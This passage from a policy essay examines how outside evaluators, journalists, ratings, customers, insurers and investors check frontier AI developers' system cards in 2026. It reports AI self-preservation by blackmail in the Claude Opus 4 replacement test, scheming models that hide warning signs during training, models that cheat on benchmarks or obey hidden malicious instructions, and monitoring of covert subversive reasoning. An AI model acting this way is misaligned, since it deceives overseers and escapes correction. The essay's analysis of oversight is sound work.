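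The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found a factual error in how Anthropic had reported a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic had relied mainly on this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could. According to the review, five of them had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and counted one of them as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

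The wording of the survey was a bigger problem. The most reassuring answer available was that replacement was unlikely ("<50% chance"). If all 16 people had believed the chance was 40%, the result would have looked the same. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged them towards a low answer. METR saw the questions only because Anthropic shared them privately.

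METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR's review of the sabotage report had used similar evidence, several weeks of public use without a major incident. Relying on evidence from public use is reasonable after a release, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model. The third review took nine weeks from its official start to publication. By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

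A reviewer who spends longer inside the company can look for evidence instead of waiting to receive it. From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with staff. The estimate of about 1.9 times in the dispute over Mythos 5.2 came from this study. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the estimate refers to the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the evidence came from models Anthropic had not released.

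METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since METR's own central estimate of the speedup is also below 2. But someone reading only the public version couldn't have known that the private evidence gave a different impression.

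Readers need to know how deep a review went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest, AAL-4, involves continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's early reviews depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to share, so they belong towards the bottom of this scale. Printing the level on the first page of each review would stop a developer from presenting a two-week test as a full audit.

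### Why the finished model may not be enough

Most tests in a system card examine the finished model, or something close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this can miss dangers that were visible earlier, particularly scheming. A scheming model can escape detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict its behaviour in other circumstances. Earlier in training, the same model may have schemed clumsily or written out its plans in plain words. Saved versions from that period, called checkpoints, could then reveal what the finished model hides.

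The developer's repairs could make this worse. When staff notice alarming behaviour during training, they may fix the faulty training task that rewarded it, or add examples of better behaviour. Each repair can be sensible, but after many rounds the developer may have selected a model that no longer shows the warning signs but still has the underlying problem. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell how many rounds there were.

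Apollo proposes letting reviewers test the checkpoints, inspect the training data, or read a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. Much of this material is secret, but some of it is easier to protect than the rest. Training data is valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so the developer can protect it by having reviewers work on its computers and limiting how much they can copy out. A clever training method may fit into two sentences, and only a confidentiality agreement stops a reviewer who has read it from passing it on. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

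Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it wants to do such assessments itself. It also says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet caught a model scheming in this sustained way outside an experiment, so nobody knows how well the methods would work. But the case for keeping a log of repairs mostly doesn't depend on these points. The log would cost little, and without it a reviewer can't distinguish a model that never misbehaved from one that its developer corrected 50 times.

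Letting reviewers start during training would also relieve the shortage of time before a release, because they can then take several weeks without delaying the launch. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio got four. SecureBio cut back its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

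### Evaluators inside the labs, September to November 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Embedded evaluators like these can follow a model through training, talk to the people who built it and ask for records they wouldn't know about from outside the company.

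A few days later Anthropic chose its first, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose other revenue if it offends Anthropic, as Arthur Andersen could have with Enron. That doesn't mean Accenture will behave the same way. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases didn't mention the issue.

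On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify who may act as an evaluator or what evaluators may see or publish, so a company could keep its promise with a very narrow review.

Anthropic's next arrangement was much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on October 15 the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR is so far the only evaluator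 in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that big banks get whole teams of inspectors and said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is right that six people can't read everything. They can still keep the company careful if they choose what to examine and nobody can predict the choice, so that freedom matters more than their number.

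On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
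2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The third claim is about past events, so a single counterexample in the records could disprove it. Apollo will have to decide whether evaluations count as internal use, since the July attack on Hugging Face began during one. The fourth claim is harder to check because a reviewer can't count the cases that escaped detection. Apollo can at least plant examples of suspicious reasoning and measure how many OpenAI's monitors detect.

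METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He approves of all four choices but argues the deal falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can come across problems that nobody planned to look for.

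### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. They said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping evaluators from working at two labs at once.

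Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8, a week before the company announced METR's terms.

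These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its reply, Anthropic concedes that it wanted approval over some evaluators, and both companies had held such rights over METR earlier in the year. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review of its survey, though it didn't veto or redact anything. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. A legal team might need to check a text for trade secrets, but it is hard to see why a communications team should have a say in a safety finding.

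Developers have good reasons to redact facts that would help attackers or competitors. Their fear of leaks is also reasonable, though evaluators can reduce the risk. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see each one. But neither concern justifies removing a conclusion because it is unwelcome. A reviewer can say that the evidence does not support a company's claim without revealing anything about how to train a model.

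Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows this distinction fairly closely. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can't publish information it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. METR has more freedom under its October terms with Anthropic. It may publicly dispute a redaction, and Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's design.

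Cases are hard when the secret facts are also the best evidence, as in METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research, which came out on November 5 under separate, older terms. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

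This argument is serious, because a report that warns about acceleration shouldn't cause more of it. But withholding evidence leaves the public in a weak position. METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's summary, acknowledges that readers must trust METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR did what it could by listing which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. A second reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality, could read the full version and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Readers would then have two independent opinions without the developer revealing anything more to its competitors.

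### Does access buy silence?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may hold back criticism without being asked to. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected what they wrote and redacted.

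Other evidence counts against the objection that access keeps reviewers silent. During that same investigation, the researchers noticed gaps in the data and kept asking about them, which extended a planned two days at OpenAI to six. They received a more complete set of transcripts on their last visit. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. In November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR said that the company's public report understated the acceleration.

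However, a sample of published reports can't include those that a developer blocked or an evaluator abandoned. METR's list of model evaluations suggests that it depends heavily on developers' cooperation. The list marks 12 of the 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026 as partnerships with developers. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR says it also occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement, but nobody can investigate an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic without permission.

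On this evidence, access probably softens the wording of reports and narrows their subjects more often than it produces false conclusions. Evaluators can easily take one precaution by announcing each review when it begins. Anthropic let METR do this during its review of the February risk report, even though Anthropic held a veto. If Anthropic had used the veto, people would have known that a review existed and asked what had happened to it. The parties could also agree on a fixed period of access at the start, so that a developer can't end the work as soon as an evaluator asks an awkward question. A standard statement on redactions also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions.

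Reviewers without access are still useful, because a developer cannot threaten to withdraw it. A blogger can call a public claim misleading on the day it appears, and an embedded team that knows more can then say whether the blogger was right.

### Protection for employees and testers

Evaluators inside a company learn a great deal from its staff, who have more to lose than the evaluators do. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed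 this characterisation and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

Both accounts could be true, since a message to an evaluator can also break a confidentiality policy. Without seeing the messages and the policy, nobody outside can judge whether the dismissals were fair. Fair or not, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Someone who isn't sure whether a conversation is allowed will probably avoid it, and the evaluator won't hear what they would have said.

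California's SB 53 bars large developers and others it covers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. But it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an engineer who tells METR that a test result is missing from a card can't count on this protection. The legislature could add to the list evaluators whom the developer has invited in, which would be a small change because they have already signed confidentiality agreements.

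Dyck and colleagues found no sign that new legal protection led more employees to expose corporate fraud, perhaps because the right to sue after a dismissal doesn't make up for losing the job. Giving employees permission in advance may therefore help more than compensating them afterwards. A developer could adopt a written rule that staff may discuss any safety matter with named evaluators, and that the company won't discipline them for it unless they knowingly lie or pass on secrets unrelated to safety. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by encouraging staff to talk to METR. The rule would be more convincing if someone outside the employee's chain of command had to approve any dismissal that involved such a conversation.

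Developers may suspend the accounts of uninvited testers or threaten to sue them, because testing a model's safeguards means sending it the kind of request that the safeguards are meant to block. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise to do neither when the research is in good faith and follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. The rules are necessary because an attacker could also claim to be doing research. A tester might have to register first, report serious flaws privately and wait for a set period before publishing. If a developer suspended an account anyway, the tester could appeal to someone outside the company.

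More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for protection from retaliation, along with broad access and independent control of findings. Large evaluators may be able to write such terms into their contracts, but a graduate student who finds an error in a card has no contract and probably no lawyer. A levy-funded pool could set aside some money to defend reviewers whose work a panel judges careful and honest, even if it turns out to be wrong.

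## The public: journalists, ratings, customers, investors and courts

Hardly any member of the public will read a system card, so most people depend on intermediaries who have another reason to read it, such as a story to sell, a contract to sign or shares to trade. These intermediaries can penalise a developer for an error, but they tend to look only for errors that matter to their own work.

### What gets into the news

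A card is most likely to make the news if it contains a vivid story backed by a number. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails it could read implied that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values.

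The story spread around the world within days, often without its context. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had milder options, such as emailing pleas to managers, it strongly preferred them. The coverage also made the behaviour look unique to Claude. A month later Anthropic published a similar experiment on 16 models, in which leading models from OpenAI, Google and others also used blackmail, several of them in most runs.

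Still, millions of people learned of a real finding they would never have come across on their own, and it was not forgotten. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report that Anthropic warned of behaviour "resembling blackmail" in its prospectus, the document for people buying its shares.

A less famous article about the same release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, did more checking. It compared the launch with Anthropic's September 2023 promise to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get third-level protections, and Obsolete could find no definition of the fourth. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did set capability thresholds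 for the fourth level. Obsolete updated the article but pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. It also conceded that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history.

So the charge was only partly right, but the article appeared on release day, got two answers from the company and required no knowledge of virology. Reporters are well placed to catch broken promises, contradictions between documents and alarming behaviour. They are much less likely to notice a missing sample size or a test that was too easy, and if they do, an editor may not want the story.

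Specialists could make such stories easier to write. The Science Media Centre in London collects scientists' comments on new research and sends them to journalists on deadline. A similar desk for system cards could send out half a page on each important finding, giving the result, the test conditions and the developer's explanation. Two specialists, each costing $300,000 a year, could cover 30 cards a year at $20,000 a card. The desk should also point reporters to findings that nobody has noticed, because otherwise it would only improve coverage of stories they had already chosen.

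### Two report cards for developers

A rating takes less time to read than a news story and lets people compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the area grades.

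In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, with scores of 2.28 and 2.01. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, one improved its overall grade, four declined and three stayed the same. The table adds grades from the July 2025 and 2024 editions. The July 2025 grades come from Asianet Newsable, and the 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

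| | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F |

The leaders improved at first and then stalled. In "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable systems, Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs in December, and the best grade in July was a D+. The panel and indicators have changed slightly between editions, so a half-grade difference may mean nothing.

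Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower scope. Researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it, with one point for each yes. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford had added harder questions and new companies by then, so the lower average doesn't show that the typical developer became a third less open.

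### Do ratings change what developers do?

The best evidence that ratings can get developers to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The researchers invited developers to submit reports on themselves, and each developer disclosed information it had never made public on about 17 indicators, on average. The average score rose by 21 points, mostly because of these new disclosures. Developers will evidently answer a specific question when someone is going to publish the score, but they may not keep doing so, since scores later fell.

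The Future of Life Institute's index is harder to credit with particular changes. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines in the US and the EU were approaching, and four other companies updated their frameworks too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the leading developers' retreat from their promises to pause as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them. Anthropic's C+ in the index did not lead it to restore its promise to pause.

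A developer can also raise its score from the Future of Life Institute without improving its cards. The institute publishes advice for each company on how to do better "with relatively modest effort". Some of that advice is demanding, such as replacing qualitative risk thresholds with numerical ones. But the institute's indicators also include completing its survey, signing voluntary codes and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still write an honest card.

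The biggest gap is that neither index was designed to detect false statements. The Future of Life Institute admits that it "must assume official reports are truthful". A developer that misreported a sabotage test would keep its grade, and might even gain from describing the test in detail. The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the July grades did not cover Fable 5.

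Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs its own tests instead. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often models cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on another benchmark, which measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Readers could compare results like these with the developers' own.

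Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia. It still reported that an Nvidia model had the worst result on hidden instructions, at 94.3%, which is mildly reassuring about its independence. The cheating test used only 25 scenarios, so small differences between the leading models are a poor basis for choosing which one to buy.

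An index could copy this approach at modest cost by choosing five claims from each card at random, trying to confirm them, and deducting points for errors that the developer refused to correct. Developers wouldn't know in advance which claims would be checked, and readers would learn something about how accurate the cards are as well as how open.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

People who favour ratings often cite restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100. Inspectors had visited before, but diners rarely saw the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to them. Revenue increased by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those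 with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the illness figures. They extended the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions would probably have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit, so the 20% figure is not good evidence that grading reduced illness.

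The reanalysis seems convincing on illness, though it doesn't rule out a modest health benefit from the grades, which could be hard to detect. It also doesn't overturn the finding that scores rose. But scores are weaker evidence of clean kitchens than hospital admissions are, because inspectors knew that a restaurant could lose its A over one point and may have scored generously.

The same could happen with system cards. If developers respond to a transparency index, their cards will include more of what the index counts, and their scores will rise. Showing that their models have become safer would take separate evidence, such as the number of serious incidents. The inspectors in Los Angeles at least went into the kitchens, whereas the two AI indices rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves.

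### Business customers

Companies that buy AI models have money at stake and often lawyers too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the index's scores don't certify how safely a particular model will perform in use. A buyer who wants more assurance has to require it in the contract.

A buyer could list in its contract the few system card claims that matter to its business, with the model version and test settings, and have the developer guarantee that they are materially accurate. The developer would have to report any correction within, say, five days, and the buyer could end the contract without penalty if a listed claim turned out to be wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's health benchmark scores 19 days after releasing the model. A hospital that signed a contract during those 19 days would have relied on the wrong figures and, without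 such a clause, might never have heard about the correction.

Customers can also make part of their payment depend on a review. For example, a hospital group buying $2 million of access could hold back 5% until an independent reviewer confirms the listed claims. That $100,000 would pay for about four person-months of review. If the claims hold up, the developer gets the money; otherwise, the hospital keeps it and pays the reviewer. The contract should allow the reviewer to publish, so that other hospitals benefit.

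Large customers can probably negotiate terms like these, though small ones can't. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic told investors that it depends on a "limited number of customers for the foreseeable future". A few of those customers acting separately could get such a clause into Anthropic's standard contract.

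Customers will mostly check benchmark scores, reliability, privacy and resistance to hacking. They have little reason to check whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Some safeguards even work against their interests, because filters that block people trying to make poisons also block some harmless chemistry, and customers notice only when their harmless requests are blocked.

### Insurers

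An insurer could overcome the free-rider problem because it covers many customers at once. Suppose it insures 400 companies that use the same model, and a hidden flaw would add $5,000 to each company's expected losses. No company would pay $60,000 for a review to avoid a $5,000 loss, but the flaw would cost the insurer $2 million. If the review has a 20% chance of finding such a flaw in time to raise premiums or exclude the risk, the insurer's expected saving is $400,000, so it would pay for the review.

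An insurer that checks system cards could offer a lower premium to companies that use models with checked cards, which would make the check valuable to the developer as well. The insurer might keep its findings private, but people could tell roughly what it thought from the premium.

Insurers have little reason to care about damage beyond what their policies cover. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster does $100 million or $100 billion of damage. International Business Times, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damages too large for it to insure. Insurance will therefore encourage checks on frequent, moderate losses, such as a coding agent deleting a client's data, but not on the catastrophes that the longest chapters of a system card address.

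### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and published a full version in October. Its shares began trading on November 19. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest offering on record.

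OpenAI is further from going public. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing, a decision that The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) links to safety. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready to list in 2027, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026).

A share offering matters for system cards because US securities law punishes misleading statements more readily than most laws do. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or is misleading because of an omission, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Lawyers for the 22 banks that worked on Anthropic's offering therefore had good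 reason to compare the prospectus with the cards, since anyone who sued could use a contradiction between the two as evidence.

The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company can be liable for a sincere opinion in a registration statement if it omits facts about how it formed that opinion and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor. "We judge the risk to be low" is such an opinion. If Anthropic had repeated an opinion like this to investors based on its 16-person staff survey, the survey's wording could have mattered in court.

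The system card is part of the registration statement only if the company incorporates it. A broader rule against securities fraud can cover cards and other public statements, but investors then have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

### What the prospectus added

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The State of AI argues that these warnings mean more than Anthropic's earlier ones, because talking about existential risk used to be good marketing, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus.

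Some passages support that view. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic telling investors that models' awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that Anthropic might fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. A reader could fairly judge the next system card against both statements.

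But liability encourages companies to warn about every risk, because a warning is a defence if the harm occurs. It doesn't encourage them to say how likely each risk is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing as closely as he reads system cards and concluded that it played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly. Wang and Soni found no figure in the filing for spending on safety research, although Anthropic had voluntarily said elsewhere that such work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

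Listed companies don't obviously write better cards either. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years, yet both ranked below Anthropic and OpenAI in the July index, neither of which was listed at the time. One possible reason is that AI models are nearly all that Anthropic sells but a smaller part of what Google and Meta sell, so an error in a card would barely affect the share price of either listed company.

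### Analysts and short sellers

Short sellers could become the most eager readers of Anthropic's cards. In the payoff test, most reviewers gain little because a developer may ignore them, but a short seller gains if the share price falls, whether or not the developer corrects anything. Suppose a short seller bets $50 million against the shares and would make $1 million if publishing a material error lowered the price by 2%. With a 20% chance of finding such an error and a 50% chance that the market reacts, the expected gain is $100,000, more than the $60,000 cost of the review.

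The 2% is a guess. Short sellers also profit from false alarms if they close their bets before anyone refutes the claims, so their reports deserve the same scrutiny as a system card, including for what they leave out. Short sellers also have to borrow the shares and can lose heavily if the price rises.

Buyers in the offering have less reason to sue for now. The law measures their damages from the price they paid, up to the offer price of $83. The shares would have to fall about 26% from their opening price of $111.50 before those buyers had a loss to claim. Shareholders also can't vote out the management. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote, and that a trust elects four of the seven directors.

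A deeper problem is that investors may not see such criticism as bad news. Two weeks after METR reported that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, Anthropic's shares sold above the price range it had set. Many things affect the price of an offering, but the criticism can't have frightened buyers much. Mowshowitz describes using AI to build better AI as Anthropic's core business plan, so some investors may have seen faster progress than the company admitted as a reason to buy.

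Investors will therefore punish inflated capability claims, concealed incidents that could drive customers away, and safety failures likely to bring lawsuits or a shutdown. They may forgive a card that understates what a model can do. Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares, however much damage the model does to other people.

### Users in court

The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. They mainly claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam broke its terms of use.

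The family's complaint draws on OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour and alleges that the company cut safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week. But the main legal claims don't require anyone to have read or believed a safety document. OpenAI's published statements matter more as evidence of what it knew and what it considered safe. A suit for deception would be harder to win, because users normally have to show that a statement influenced them, and very few teenagers read system cards.

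Such suits can still expose weaknesses in a card. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A card that reports only a model's answers to single prompts would miss that problem. The GPT-5 card came out the same month, and a reviewer who had read the complaint would have known to look for the gap on emotional dependency that Khuu and colleagues found.

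Courts can also order a company to hand over test records and emails, which bloggers cannot do. The records come out late, and often stay secret because the parties settle. Judges could refuse to seal safety-test records without a specific reason, and plaintiffs' lawyers could insist on keeping the right to pass them to independent reviewers. But a plaintiff must be able to trace an injury to the product, so a badly designed sabotage test that has not yet hurt anyone will not come before a judge this way.

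### People who are neither customers nor shareholders

Buyers, insurers and investors have weak reasons to check a system card's claims about harm to third parties, even though these are the most serious claims in it. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model or owned shares in its developer, and their family might not be able to establish which model the attacker used.

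Large pension and index funds are a partial exception. They own small pieces of most listed companies, so a disaster that damages the whole economy would hurt them even if Anthropic's own shares did well. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could be eligible for the Nasdaq-100 share index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would have to buy its shares if it were added. Pension and index funds can't outvote the founders, but they could jointly pay for reviews of the biology and loss-of-control chapters and publicly ask the company about the results. Twenty funds splitting a $100,000 review would pay $5,000 each. Their aim would be to protect their portfolios, which is only roughly the same as protecting people.

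Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. US federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show an actual or imminent injury of their own, which is hard to do when everyone shares the risk. The developers' own cards would be obvious evidence for the claim that they knew, which could make them more guarded in future cards.

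Journalists and rating organisations can act without a victim or a financial loss, so they are better placed to scrutinise claims about harm to bystanders. But this work attracts few readers, so someone needs to fund it. A foundation could pay for an annual check of perhaps ten such claims, chosen from all the leading developers' cards, and publish each result under the developer's name. At $100,000 a claim, this would cost $1 million a year, and a reporter could explain the results in one article.

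## Rival labs: expert critics with a conflict of interest

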